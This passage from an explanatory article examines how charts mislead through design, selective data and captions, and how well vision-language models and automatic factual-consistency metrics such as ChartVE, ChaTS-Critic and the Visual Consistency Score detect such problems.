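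The agents included small, inexpensive models from Google and Anthropic, and those companies' strongest models might do better. A model that describes a chart also doesn't have to repair it, but it still has to decide whether anything needs attention, and these agents often got that wrong.

### Why most warnings could be false

False alarms matter more when misleading charts are rare. About 69% of the charts in Misviz are misleading because such charts were sought out for the dataset. The share is presumably much lower in newspapers, reports and textbooks, so a detector would process far more sound charts that it could wrongly flag.

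Suppose a browser tool adds a warning to the description of any chart it judges misleading, and performs as o3 did on Misviz, flagging 90% of misleading charts and 31% of sound ones. If 5% of charts are misleading, 1,000 charts would include 50 misleading ones and 950 sound ones. The tool would flag 45 of the misleading charts (0.90 × 50) and about 295 of the sound ones (0.31 × 950), so about 87% of its 340 warnings would be false.

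In general, if *p* is the share of charts that mislead, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of warnings that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The next table uses the same detector and varies only the share of misleading charts. These shares are assumed, except for the 69% measured in Misviz.

| Share of charts that mislead | Correct warnings per 1,000 charts | False warnings per 1,000 charts | Share of warnings that are false |
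|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (as in Misviz) | 621 | 96 | 13% |
| 20% | 180 | 248 | 58% |
| 5% | 45 | 295 | 87% |
| 1% | 9 | 307 | 97% |

The same tool could look reliable on a benchmark and be nearly useless on ordinary charts. If 5% of charts mislead, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31% to below 5% for most of its warnings to be right. For nine out of ten warnings to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

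Setting a higher bar for warnings would help, but not enough by itself. With the three-message prompt in Lo and Qu's second experiment, ChatGPT flagged only 1 of 12 sound charts, but it also caught only 16 of 30 misleading ones. At those rates, 1,000 charts of which 5% were misleading would produce about 27 correct warnings and 79 false ones. Twelve sound charts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but the calculation shows that about three-quarters of warnings can be false even when a detector appears cautious.

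Screen-reader users usually can't look at the chart to dismiss a false warning, as sighted readers can, so they have to either trust every warning or learn to ignore them all.

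## Missing data, selective data and misleading captions

A chart can mislead through its choice of data even if its axis starts at zero, its years are evenly spaced and every bar is labeled. Tufte's lie factor can't detect this, because it compares the graphic only with the data shown in it. The text beside a chart can also mislead when the chart itself is sound.

### A trend that depends on the start date

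Suppose a town's home sales were as follows:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 900 | 840 | 600 | 660 | 720 | 780 |

A real-estate agency that wants buyers to hurry could chart these sales from 2020, and a critic of the town's housing policy could chart them from 2018. Both charts would end in 2023 and use accurate figures and a zero baseline.

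| Start of chart | Change to 2023 | Slope of the best-fitting straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −13.3% | −25.7 homes a year |
| 2019 | −7.1% | 0 |
| 2020 | +30.0% | +60 homes a year |

"Home sales rose 30% from 2020 to 2023" accurately describes the agency's chart, and "Home sales fell 13% from 2018 to 2023" accurately describes the critic's. The shorter window suits someone who wants to know whether the market has picked up since its low point, and the longer one suits someone who wants to know whether it has fully recovered. Without the dates, a description can mislead. "Home sales are rising" fits the agency's chart, but a reader will take it as a statement about the market in general. Even if the description includes the dates, the reader won't learn from it that 2020 was an unusually bad year.

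*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) describes a Twitter user who compared American COVID-19 cases in July and early August of 2020 with those in the same weeks of 2021, and argued from the higher 2021 curve that vaccination had failed. The chart left out the sharp fall in cases during the initial vaccine rollout in early 2021. Another post used a chart of annual deaths in Sweden from 2010 to 2020 to argue that people were exaggerating the pandemic, although the 2020 figure, the last in the series, was still incomplete.

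### Omitted groups and totals without rates

Designers can select groups as well as dates. Sweden had fewer compulsory restrictions than its neighbors, and skeptical posts often presented charts of its COVID-19 deaths falling toward zero as proof that restrictions were unnecessary. The posts left out neighboring countries that had fewer deaths. Lisnic and colleagues accept that a single case can fairly illustrate a large dataset, as long as readers can find the rest of the evidence.

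Other charts include every group but leave out how large each one is. In 2021 the CDC, the American public health agency, published a chart of an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, in which most of the cases were among vaccinated people. Some people on Twitter took this to mean that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders." Invented figures show what is wrong with the inference:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
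|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Cases | 45 | 20 |
| Cases per 100 people | 5 | 20 |

A chart of the cases alone would have a vaccinated bar more than twice as tall as the other. "Vaccinated people accounted for 69% of cases" would be a true description of it, yet an unvaccinated person was four times as likely to catch the disease. If *v* is the vaccinated share of the population and *k* is a vaccinated person's risk divided by an unvaccinated person's, then:

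vaccinated share of cases = *vk* / (*vk* + 1 − *v*)

Here *v* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.25, which gives 0.225/0.325, or 69%. The vaccinated share of cases approaches 1 as *v* does, however well the vaccine works. The CDC's report explained this in its text but not on the chart, so anyone who shared only the chart omitted the explanation, and a model that receives only the image doesn't have it.

### How the drawing of gaps changes judgments

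Sometimes data are missing because nobody collected them. Suppose a clinic recorded 50 visits in January, 54 in February, nothing in March because its computer failed, and 62 in April. A line that joins February to April passes through 58 in March and suggests steady growth. If the software fills the gap with a zero instead, the chart shows a collapse and a recovery. A model could write "visits rose every month" about the first chart and "visits fell to zero in March" about the second, but the data support neither claim.

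Song and Szafir (2018), in *Where's My Data?*, tested how such choices affect people. They made charts of tweets per minute over an hour and removed up to 30% of the 60 values at random. They filled the gaps with zeros, with the average of the remaining values, or with points on a straight line between the neighboring values. In one experiment, 64 people looked at line charts and judged which half hour had more tweets on average. The table shows how their answers scored against the values that remained.

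| Gaps filled with | Correct answers | Rated data quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between neighbors | 80.7% | 4.43 |
| Average of the remaining values | 77.1% | 4.24 |
| Zeros | 72.9% | 3.77 |

Another 80 people judged which half hour had the greater rate of change. The filling method made no significant difference, and they were right only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

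Song and Szafir also varied how the charts marked the missing values. This didn't significantly affect accuracy in either task, but it did affect trust. In the task about averages, people rated data quality lower when the chart left the missing values out (3.60) than when it showed estimates with error bars joined to the line (4.53).

The participants had learned in a tutorial that some values were guesses, which a reader of a news site might never find out. The values were also missing at random, whereas a hospital might stop reporting during its busiest week, and a straight line across the gap would hide the peak. Marking the estimates may still help people use them. In a later experiment, Song, Fu and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* that people who saw error bars for missing values weighed the evidence more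 consistently. People who saw no error bars had trouble comparing incomplete items with the others.

A gap in the data can be hard or impossible to see on a chart. Song and Szafir point out that a missing bar on a bar chart looks exactly like a zero. *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data* (Sarma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) says that most tools for exploring data plot only complete records, so a record with one missing value disappears. The two penguins absent from the scatter plot in Eliza and Rahman's study are a harmless example. *Looks Good To Me* (2018) notes that whether a flaw in the data is visible depends on settings such as the width of a histogram's bars or the opacity of a plot's dots.

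### Sound charts with faulty arguments

To find out how people mislead with charts in practice, Lisnic and colleagues annotated 9,958 COVID-19 posts that contained charts, all from May 2020 to September 2021. Unusually, they didn't select posts for being misleading. Most of the posts were neutral updates, but 1,539 used a chart to support an opinion, and 1,291 of those (84%) contained a reasoning error.

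| | Supported official measures (517 posts) | Opposed them (954) | Promoted alternatives (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | 27.9% | 39.8% | 75.0% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 42.2% | 43.5% | 85.3% |
| Arbitrary threshold | 1.5% | 46.6% | 0.0% |
| Ignored statistical context | 14.7% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Any reasoning error | 62.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Any design fault | 10.4% | 13.5% | 10.3% |

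The alternatives were mainly the drugs hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin. An arbitrary threshold is a cutoff with no recognized basis. For example, one post dismissed the pandemic because "only" 1 in 23 British deaths was from COVID-19, though no standard defines what share would be serious. People on the other side also made mistakes, including one who argued that vaccines worked because only one of 102,000 vaccinated people had died, without giving the death rate among the unvaccinated.

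Only about 11% of the posts with reasoning errors also had a design fault; the rest misled with a chart that followed the usual rules. Design faults were about as common in neutral posts (12.4%). The author misread the chart in just 10 posts.

In a typical causal argument, a post about Uruguay marked the start of vaccination on a chart of cases, just before a large spike, and implied that the vaccine had caused the spike. The chart and the date were accurate, so checking each fact would not reveal the error, which was to infer causation from timing. A description that repeated the annotation, "Cases surged after vaccination began," would also be true, but many readers would make the same inference.

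The 89% depends partly on how Lisnic and colleagues defined a misleading post. They counted a post only if its author drew a faulty conclusion in words. They also found design faults in 1,043 neutral posts, and some of those charts may have misled readers who never wrote about it. Still, their results help correct the impression given by collections of charts that people have already labeled as misleading. In the collection of 1,143 such charts that Rho and colleagues cite, 57% had comparable design faults and only 7% were faithful charts with a misleading message. People seem to report charts that look wrong, so benchmarks built from their reports will contain few misleading charts that look correct.

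People also struggle to agree on what is misleading. When four people rated 400 of the posts for deceptiveness, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it only to 0.35. Their views on the pandemic and their opinions about design rules influenced their ratings.

### What models detect without being told

*True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) used the same collection to test GPT-5.4 and 15 open-weight models. The test included 2,336 posts, of which 1,168 were misleading posts retrieved because they were still online and 1,168 were others added to them. "Misleading" here covers both design faults and reasoning errors.

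The models went through six experiments. Three asked which persuasive techniques made a chart misleading, and three asked what its author might have intended. Within each set of three, the models received progressively more information:

- The chart may or may not be misleading.
- The chart is misleading.
- The chart is misleading, and these are its errors.

Only the least informative prompt left the models to decide for themselves whether a chart misled. Blasilli and Angelini scored those decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. When half the posts are misleading, it depends only on the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

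MCC = (*d* − *f*) / √[(*d* + *f*)(2 − *d* − *f*)]

The table gives results for five models from the experiment on persuasive techniques.

| Model | Misleading posts flagged | Other posts flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 66.7% | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.9% | 28.9% | 0.22 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.8% | 74.5% | 0.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.9% | 91.6% | 0.14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 65.0% | 51.9% | 0.13 |

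GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 16 models, though it flagged two-thirds of the posts the annotators considered sound. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all the posts. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable disagreements, given how much people differed over the same collection, but a model that flags nearly every post isn't distinguishing misleading posts from sound ones.

The models' explanations were also much the same whether or not a post was misleading, and they varied more with the subject of the chart than with the type of error. Most models blamed the selection of data for almost every kind of error, including faults in how the chart was drawn. That criticism is easy to make because every chart leaves something out. When the prompt listed the actual errors, the models' ratings of persuasive techniques became roughly twice as sensitive to the type of error, so the models were evidently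 better at explaining a known problem than at finding one.

Blasilli and Angelini repeated the tests on 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts from an annual event at a visualization conference. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% of them, Gemma 3 flagged 99% and InternVL3.5 only about 30%. The researchers treat GPT-5.4's result as detection and Gemma's as indiscriminate flagging. But the gallery has no sound charts, and a model that flags two-thirds of sound posts would correctly flag many of the gallery's charts just because it flags most of what it is shown.

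The models were also cued to look for problems. Even the least informative prompt mentioned that the chart might contain "distortions, manipulations, or design choices" that misrepresent the data. Mahbub and colleagues note that people usually read charts without such a cue. Someone who asks a model to describe a chart also rarely supplies one. Without the cue, models would probably flag fewer charts of both kinds, so the detection rates in the table are likely higher than in ordinary use.

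### Reasoning errors compared with design errors

The posts in that study mixed faulty charts with faulty arguments. In March 2026, Lalai, Shah and colleagues, in *When Visuals Aren’t the Problem*, separated the two by sorting 3,015 pairs of charts and captions into four groups:

| | Sound caption | Misleading caption |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chart | 611 | 793 |
| Misleading chart | 1,110 | 501 |

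Eight models received definitions of seven reasoning errors and seven design errors and had to identify which applied to each chart and its caption. The main measure was F1, which combines recall (the share of real errors that a model finds) with precision (the share of its reports that are right) and runs from 0 to 1. All eight models did better when only the chart was misleading than when only the caption was. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 on misleading charts and 0.50 on misleading captions, and GPT-5 scored 0.67 and 0.53.

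The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The misleading captions came from Twitter, while many of the misleading charts came from the Reddit forum r/dataisugly, where members post charts because their faults are obvious. The averages also hide large differences between types of error, as GPT-5's results show:

| Error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cause inferred from correlation | 85% | 56% |
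| Cherry-picking | 80% | 39% |
| Arbitrary threshold | 50% | 64% |
| Ignored statistical context | 98% | 7% |
| Dual axes | 97% | 82% |
| Truncated axis | 62% | 49% |
| Inverted axis | 11% | 23% |

GPT-5 found nearly every caption that ignored statistical context, but only because it also reported this error in 59% of the pairs that didn't have it. It was much better at noticing causal claims than inverted axes. Lalai and colleagues suggest that some reasoning errors are easier to detect because they come with recognizable wording, such as explicit causal language.

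Gemini 3 Pro found only 9% of the arbitrary thresholds in captions from real posts, but 79% of those in captions that researchers had written to contain specific errors. People probably make an error more obvious when they are writing an example of it than when they are trying to win an argument. High scores on invented captions may therefore be weak evidence that a model can find errors in real ones.

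False alarms were common here too. When both the chart and the caption were sound, Gemini 3 Pro reported no errors in only 47% of pairs, and GPT-5 in only 30%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model, reached 73%, but it missed most of the real errors.

### What the image cannot show

Better models could avoid many of these mistakes, but no model can recover data that was left out of the chart. The agency's chart of home sales covers only 2020 to 2023. If the town had sold 200 homes in 2018 and 300 in 2019, instead of 900 and 840, the chart would look the same, but the rise would be part of a long boom instead of a partial recovery. A model with only the image cannot tell which is true. Lo and Qu included "selective data" among the problems in their 2024 tests, but a model can detect it from an image only through clues, such as an axis that skips most of the year.

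A model can sometimes find the missing information elsewhere. It may have learned a well-known series in training, such as national COVID-19 cases, or it may be able to look up the full data if the chart names its source. Lalai and colleagues didn't give their models search tools, and acknowledge that such tools might improve results for errors about data quality and scientific studies.

A model can still report the limits of what it sees:

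| Missing from the chart | Visible clue | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | The first date on the axis | "Sales rose 30% from 2020 to 2023, the period shown." |
| One month's data | A space with no bar | "There is no bar for March, which could mean zero or no data." |
| The size of each group | An axis labeled "cases" | "These are numbers of cases, not rates." |
| Evidence of a cause | An event marked before a rise | "Cases rose after this date. The chart doesn't show why." |

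Most of these additions take only a few words. A general warning that earlier data might lead to a different conclusion would be less useful, because it applies to every chart with a start date and readers would soon ignore it.

Notes printed on the chart also belong in the description. In one post from Lisnic and colleagues' collection, a user argued that COVID-19 vaccines didn't work, since Iceland had a far higher vaccination rate than Nigeria and 119 times as many cases. One of the post's charts carried a note that limited testing could make the count of deaths inaccurate. A model could have included that note in its description, but not the fact that Iceland was carrying out over 200 times as many tests per person as Nigeria, which wasn't in the image.

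## How factual-consistency metrics score a chart summary

A factual-consistency metric automatically scores whether the statements in a description agree with the chart or its data. Researchers usually rely on such scores to compare models because checking by hand is slow. When Lim and colleagues timed people comparing captions directly with charts, each comparison took about 145 seconds, so checking 1,000 captions would take about 40 hours. Some systems also use these metrics to decide which sentences a reader gets.

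### Why shared words are a poor guide

Older metrics compare a description with a reference, a description someone has already written for the same chart. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the description's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE, from text summarization, measures how much of the reference appears in the description.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with "A outperforms B" and "B outperforms A," which mean opposite things but share every word. BLEU also counts sequences of two, three and four words, so it can tell these two short sentences apart, but this helps much less with longer ones, such as "Home sales rose from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016."

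| Description | Words shared with the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Home sales fell from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016." | 10 of 11 | 0.74 |
| "The number of houses sold went up by about 5%." | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The first description shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, 8 of its 10 two-word sequences, 6 of its 9 three-word sequences and 5 of its 8 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives this false description a high score of 0.74, while the true description scores 0.

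References can also be wrong. Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, had volunteers check the reference summaries for 60 Statista charts from the Chart-to-Text collection. The charts didn't support 40% of the sentences, often because the writer had added outside information. A model that learns to add similar information can raise its BLEU score with unsupported claims.

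In the same study, a version of Google's PaLI model with extra training on these summaries scored 41 out of 100 on BLEU, while PaLM 2, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 15. The order reversed on the researchers' own factual metric, where PaLI scored 0.49 and PaLM 2 scored 0.89. PaLM 2 was also part of that metric, which may have raised its score, but a gap this large suggests that PaLI's BLEU score came mostly from imitating the references' style.

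### CHOCOLATE and the 82% figure

Work on scoring chart captions for factual accuracy began with Huang, Zhou and colleagues' *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023). They had people label the errors in captions from six systems and called the resulting dataset CHOCOLATE ("Captions Have Often ChOsen Lies About The Evidence"). The table applies their error types to the home-sales chart.

| Error type | Example |
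|---|---|
| Value | "Buyers bought 18,303 homes in 2016." |
| Label | "The highest sales were in 2015." |
| Trend | "Home sales fell." |
| Magnitude | "Home sales soared." |
| Out of context | "Apartments sold fastest." |
| Nonsense | A broken sentence or a string of symbols |

The annotators also marked grammatical errors, but these didn't count as factual errors. A magnitude error is any description of a degree of change that is unfaithful to the chart, such as calling a smooth increase sharp. This definition is hard to apply to misleading charts because it doesn't specify whether a description should match the bars or the numbers when they disagree.

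Three of the systems, ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart, were small models trained specially on charts. The fourth used the program DePlot to turn the chart into a table, which GPT-4 then described. The other two were GPT-4V and Google's Bard, the strongest general models in the study. All six systems described charts from VisText and the Pew Research Center. The annotators found factual errors in 2,762 of the 5,323 sentences (52%) and in 974 of the 1,187 captions (82%). Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

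The 82% depends heavily on the length of the captions, because one false sentence makes the whole caption count as false. The results for VisText charts show how much difference this makes:

| System | Sentences per caption | Sentences without a factual error | Captions without a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniChart | 1.6 | 56.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7 | 62.9% | 17.0% |

GPT-4V was more accurate per sentence, but it wrote over three times as many sentences, which left far fewer of its captions free of errors. It did better on the Pew charts, most of which have their values printed on them. There, 81.6% of its sentences and half of its captions were correct.

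In a sample of 30 GPT-4V captions of VisText charts, magnitude errors were uncommon, but only 17 sentences made a claim about magnitude, and 4 of those were wrong.

### How far newer models have improved

The 82% figure describes models from 2023, and newer ones read charts much better. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) retested 107 difficult questions that GPT-4V had answered wrongly in every trial. Switching to GPT-5 helped, but rewording the prompt did not. This selection of questions favors GPT-5 because it set GPT-4V's baseline score at zero.

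Oamen and colleagues provide better evidence about written descriptions. They had GPT-4o compare models' descriptions of their unaltered figures with expert ones and deduct points for errors and omissions. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.2. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.18 penalties per figure for wrong numbers and 0.14 for wrong trends. Its most common error, at 0.48 per figure, was attaching a value, color or label to the wrong part of the chart.

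GPT-5.2 also received only 0.01 penalties per figure for invented content, but that number is probably too low. When people checked 120 descriptions from four of the models, they found invented content in 30. GPT-4o caught it in only 2 of those 30. Neither study repeats the CHOCOLATE annotation, so there is no number directly comparable to the 82%.

### ChartVE: asking whether the chart supports each sentence

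Huang and colleagues also built a metric called ChartVE, short for chart visual entailment. A chart entails a sentence if the sentence must be true given what the chart shows. ChartVE takes a chart image and a caption and produces a score from 0 to 1. It doesn't need a reference caption or a data table.

To train it, the researchers needed many true and false sentences about charts. They took the true ones from existing collections. Some came from captions in VisText and Chart-to-Text. Others began as questions and answers about charts, which a language model turned into statements. For example, "How many homes were sold in 2016?" and "16,303" would become "16,303 homes were sold in 2016."

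They then made false sentences in three ways:

1. A program looked for a value or label from the chart's data table in a true sentence and replaced it with another from the same column. "16,303 homes were sold in 2016" might become "15,509 homes were sold in 2016."
2. It replaced a trend word with its opposite, so "sales increased" became "sales decreased."
3. It paired the chart with a sentence about a different chart.

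This produced about 595,000 examples, including those set aside for testing. The method has two weaknesses. First, none of the three changes creates a magnitude error, so ChartVE was not deliberately trained to reject "soared" when sales had barely risen. Second, some of the "true" sentences were probably unsupported, given how many unsupported sentences Krichene and colleagues found in Chart-to-Text's reference summaries.

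ChartVE itself is a version of UniChart with extra training on these examples. For each sentence in a caption, it receives the chart and the question "Does the image entail this statement?" The model assigns one number to the answer "yes" (*y*) and another to "no" (*n*), and a formula converts them into an entailment score:

sentence score = *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*)

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 0.88. If the two numbers are equal, it is 0.5. The caption's score is the lowest of its sentences' scores:

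caption score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

A caption's score is that of its lowest-scoring sentence, so a caption with sentence scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.12 gets 0.12. An average would give 0.65 and could hide one false sentence among several true ones. But taking the minimum also penalizes long captions. If ChartVE wrongly gave a low score to one true sentence in ten, independently of the others, a six-sentence caption with no errors would have a 47% chance of a low score (1 − 0.9⁶). Information that the caption omits doesn't affect the score.

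### How weak is a correlation of 0.178?

Huang and colleagues tested ChartVE by comparing its scores with the human labels in CHOCOLATE. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If *C* is the number of pairs of captions that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table compares ChartVE with GPT-4V and Bard, which the researchers also used as judges.

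| Captions from | ChartVE | GPT-4V as judge | Bard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and Bard | 0.178 | 0.157 | −0.014 |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 0.091 | 0.205 | 0.105 |
| Small chart models | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.291 |

ChartVE had the highest tau of the nine methods tested on captions from the two vision-language models, but at 0.178 it was still very low. If there were no ties, this would mean that ChartVE ordered 59% of caption pairs the same way people did, compared with 50% for guessing. There were many ties, however, because people judged each caption only as factual or not, and ties can lower tau even for a good metric.

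The AUC avoids this problem. ChartVE had an AUC of 0.646, which means it would score a correct caption higher than an incorrect one about 65% of the time. That might be enough to detect a large difference between two models over thousands of captions, provided the captions were similar in length and style, but it is far too unreliable to tell a reader whether to trust a particular caption.

Results for ordinary text offer a rough comparison. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) tested metrics that check whether a source supports a statement. Their highest Kendall correlation with human judgments was 0.297, and the paper concludes that even the best metrics do not match those judgments well.

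ChartVE does better on captions from the small chart models, whose mistakes include nonsense and claims about things not in the chart. Errors by GPT-4V and Bard are harder to catch because finding them often requires working out a point's exact position against the axes. ChartVE does poorly on captions from the DePlot system, possibly because these captions sometimes refer to "columns" and "entries," words that were missing from ChartVE's training data.

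A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. When GPT-4V judged corrected versions of captions written by GPT-4V and Bard, it approved 61% of its own corrections but only 36% of those made by a method Huang and colleagues designed. Human annotators, however, found about half as many errors in the captions corrected by that method as in those corrected by GPT-4V.

In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with at most 9 billion parameters as judges. The best, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with larger models about 80% of the time when choosing between two answers about a chart. Agreement with GPT-4o was only 69% for captions about statistics and trends, and GPT-4o's own judgments can be wrong. Some judges also favored an answer because of its position or length. Two models scored 0%, apparently because they didn't follow the instructions or the required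 answer format.

### ChaTS-Critic: checking sentences against a table

Krichene and colleagues' metric, ChaTS-Critic, also takes a chart image and a summary and checks one sentence at a time, but it first uses DePlot to convert the chart into a table. PaLM 2 then compares the sentence with the table, reasoning step by step, and outputs "true" or "false." It does this eight times, and the share of "true" outputs is the sentence's score. With a threshold of 0.75, a sentence with seven "true" outputs (0.875) passes and one with five (0.625) fails. The summary's score is the share of its sentences that pass.

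This rule is more forgiving than ChartVE's minimum. A five-sentence summary with one failed sentence scores 0.8, however serious the error.

The researchers compared these decisions with human judgments on the 60 Statista charts. People judged 75% of the sentences in PaLM 2's summaries to be supported, and ChaTS-Critic passed 91% of those. Based on the published accuracy figures, it also passed about half of the unsupported sentences. For whole summaries, its Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.41, compared with 0.15 for BLEU. These results don't show that ChaTS-Critic is better than ChartVE, which was evaluated with Kendall's tau on different captions.

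Some of the disagreements arise because the volunteers and PaLM 2 had different rules. The volunteers could accept a general definition if they knew it was correct, while the examples in PaLM 2's prompt reject a definition that the table doesn't mention. One of those examples is also wrong, because it calculates a total of 2,706,071 households in Denmark, describes this as roughly 2.7 million, and then labels the claim "roughly 2.7 million" false.

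Other errors come from the table. Replacing DePlot's tables with the original data made almost no difference to ChaTS-Critic's results on the Statista charts, but DePlot had trained on similar charts. On VisText charts, Huang and colleagues scored the accuracy of DePlot's tables at 16 out of 100 before further training and 78 after it.

In another example from Krichene and colleagues, a Portuguese-language chart gave the percentage of women at each level of education who had received an antimalarial drug during pregnancy. DePlot's table omitted the subtitle that explained this, and the resulting summary stated that "the percentage of women with no education is 13%." The number matches the table, so checking the sentence against the same table would not reveal the mistake.

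### ChaTS-Pi: removing the sentences that fail

ChaTS-Pi uses these scores to produce a summary instead of just grading one. It takes a chart, has a model write ten candidate summaries, and removes every sentence that ChaTS-Critic fails. It then chooses the candidate that lost the smallest share of its sentences and outputs what remains. The volunteers' judgments show the effect of each step:

| Method | Sentences supported by the chart | Sentences judged relevant |
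|---|---|---|
| One summary from PaLM 2 | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One summary, failed sentences removed | 85.2% | 69.1% |
| Best of ten, nothing removed | 89.4% | 58.9% |
| Best of ten, failed sentences removed | 92.7% | 57.1% |

Choosing among ten summaries improved accuracy more than removing sentences did, but it made the summaries less relevant. The chosen summaries were longer, averaging 5.0 sentences before any removals, compared with 4.3 for a single summary. Krichene and colleagues explain that the most relevant sentences tend to be complex, with several statistics or calculations, and that ChaTS-Critic tends to score simpler ones higher. A summary full of simple statements can therefore score higher than one that makes a more useful comparison.

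Removing sentences can also damage the text around them. If a summary loses "Sales peaked in March" but keeps "They then fell for six months," the reader no longer knows when the fall began. The volunteers rated slightly fewer summaries as fully grammatical when the system only removed sentences (86.0%, down from 87.9%), but there was no such drop when it removed sentences after choosing the best of ten.

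### The Visual Consistency Score: redrawing the chart

Lim and colleagues' Visual Consistency Score (VCS) tests whether a caption contains enough correct information to reproduce the chart. It takes the original image and the caption, and needs neither a reference caption nor a data table. The calculation has three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the caption into Python code for drawing a chart. If the code fails, Claude receives the error message and tries again until it runs.
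2. The code draws a new chart.
3. A vision encoder called SigLIP2 turns the original and the new chart into lists of numbers, and a formula measures how similar the lists are.

The formula is cosine similarity. If *u* and *v* are the two lists, it multiplies their matching entries, adds the results and divides by the lists' lengths as vectors:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Identical images score 1, and a model's VCS is its average score over many charts. Lim and colleagues also compare the text in the two images. They used this measure to show how models trained on ordinary captions learn to leave out a chart's text.

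In a test of the metric, people chose between pairs of captions for the same chart. The table shows how often the caption they preferred also had the higher score. BERTScore, unlike BLEU and ROUGE, compares numerical representations of words' meanings, so it can give credit for a paraphrase.

| Metric | More informative | More accurate | Fewer invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 55.3% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
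| BLEU | 60.5% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| BERTScore | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| VCS | 79.3% | 77.0% | 77.3% |

VCS matched people's judgments most often on all three questions, while ROUGE did only slightly better than chance. But each metric's results are nearly the same across the questions, which suggests that people usually preferred the same caption on all three. The test therefore can't show whether VCS detects false statements or mainly gives higher scores to more detailed captions.

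Further checks suggest that the score detects some false statements poorly. When Lim and colleagues corrected caption errors by hand, the score rose by 6.1% for invented axis details and 4.7% for a missing data series, but only 1.3% for a wrong maximum or minimum. Naming the wrong year as the peak is a serious mistake for a reader, but it hardly changes the redrawn chart.

The scores also cover a narrow range. With one version of the encoder, a model scored 0.77 when trained on ordinary captions and 0.88 when trained on detailed ones, even though it preserved far less of the charts' text after training on ordinary captions. The encoder can represent two charts as broadly similar even when they show different data.

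The code can introduce errors of its own. Lim and colleagues checked 100 captions from the model with the lowest VCS and found that for 4% of them, Claude had made up data to fill gaps in the caption. A correct caption can also lose points because of a programming mistake.

Wang and colleagues object that VCS requires details that real descriptions rarely include, since most summarize the main findings. "Home sales rose 5.1%" is true and useful, but it would probably score badly because it lacks the sales figures Claude needs to draw the bars.

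## Why a high score can accompany a misleading omission

Factual-consistency metrics check the sentences in a description, so a sentence left out can't lower the score. "Home sales increased from 2015 to 2016" is true whether or not the reader learns that the axis starts at 15,000. With some metrics, adding the missing sentence can lower the score.

### Why adding a true sentence rarely helps

Suppose a metric gives each sentence *s* in a description a score *f*(*s*) between 0 and 1. Let *u* be a true sentence that the description omits, such as one about the axis. ChartVE uses the lowest sentence score as the score for the whole caption, so adding *u* has this effect:

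new score = min(old score, *f*(*u*)) ≤ old score

Adding *u* can never raise the score. The score stays the same if the metric rates *u* at least as highly as the lowest-rated sentence already there, and falls otherwise.

ChaTS-Critic scores a description by the share of its sentences that pass. If *p* of *k* sentences pass, adding *u* changes the score from *p*/*k* to (*p* + 1)/(*k* + 1) if *u* passes and to *p*/(*k* + 1) if it fails. Adding *u* again cannot raise a perfect score. If the description has a failed sentence, adding a *u* that passes raises the score, for example from 2/3 to 3/4, but adding "The chart has two bars" would raise it by just as much.

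The table applies both rules to the four home-sales descriptions. The sentence scores are invented for illustration. The disclosure gets the lowest score because it combines an axis value with a comparison of heights, and checkers tend to rate complex sentences lower.

| Description | Sentence scores (illustrative) | Lowest score | Share of sentences scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
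| "Rose sharply" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| "Rose 5.1%" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| "Rose 5.1%," plus disclosure | 0.92, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

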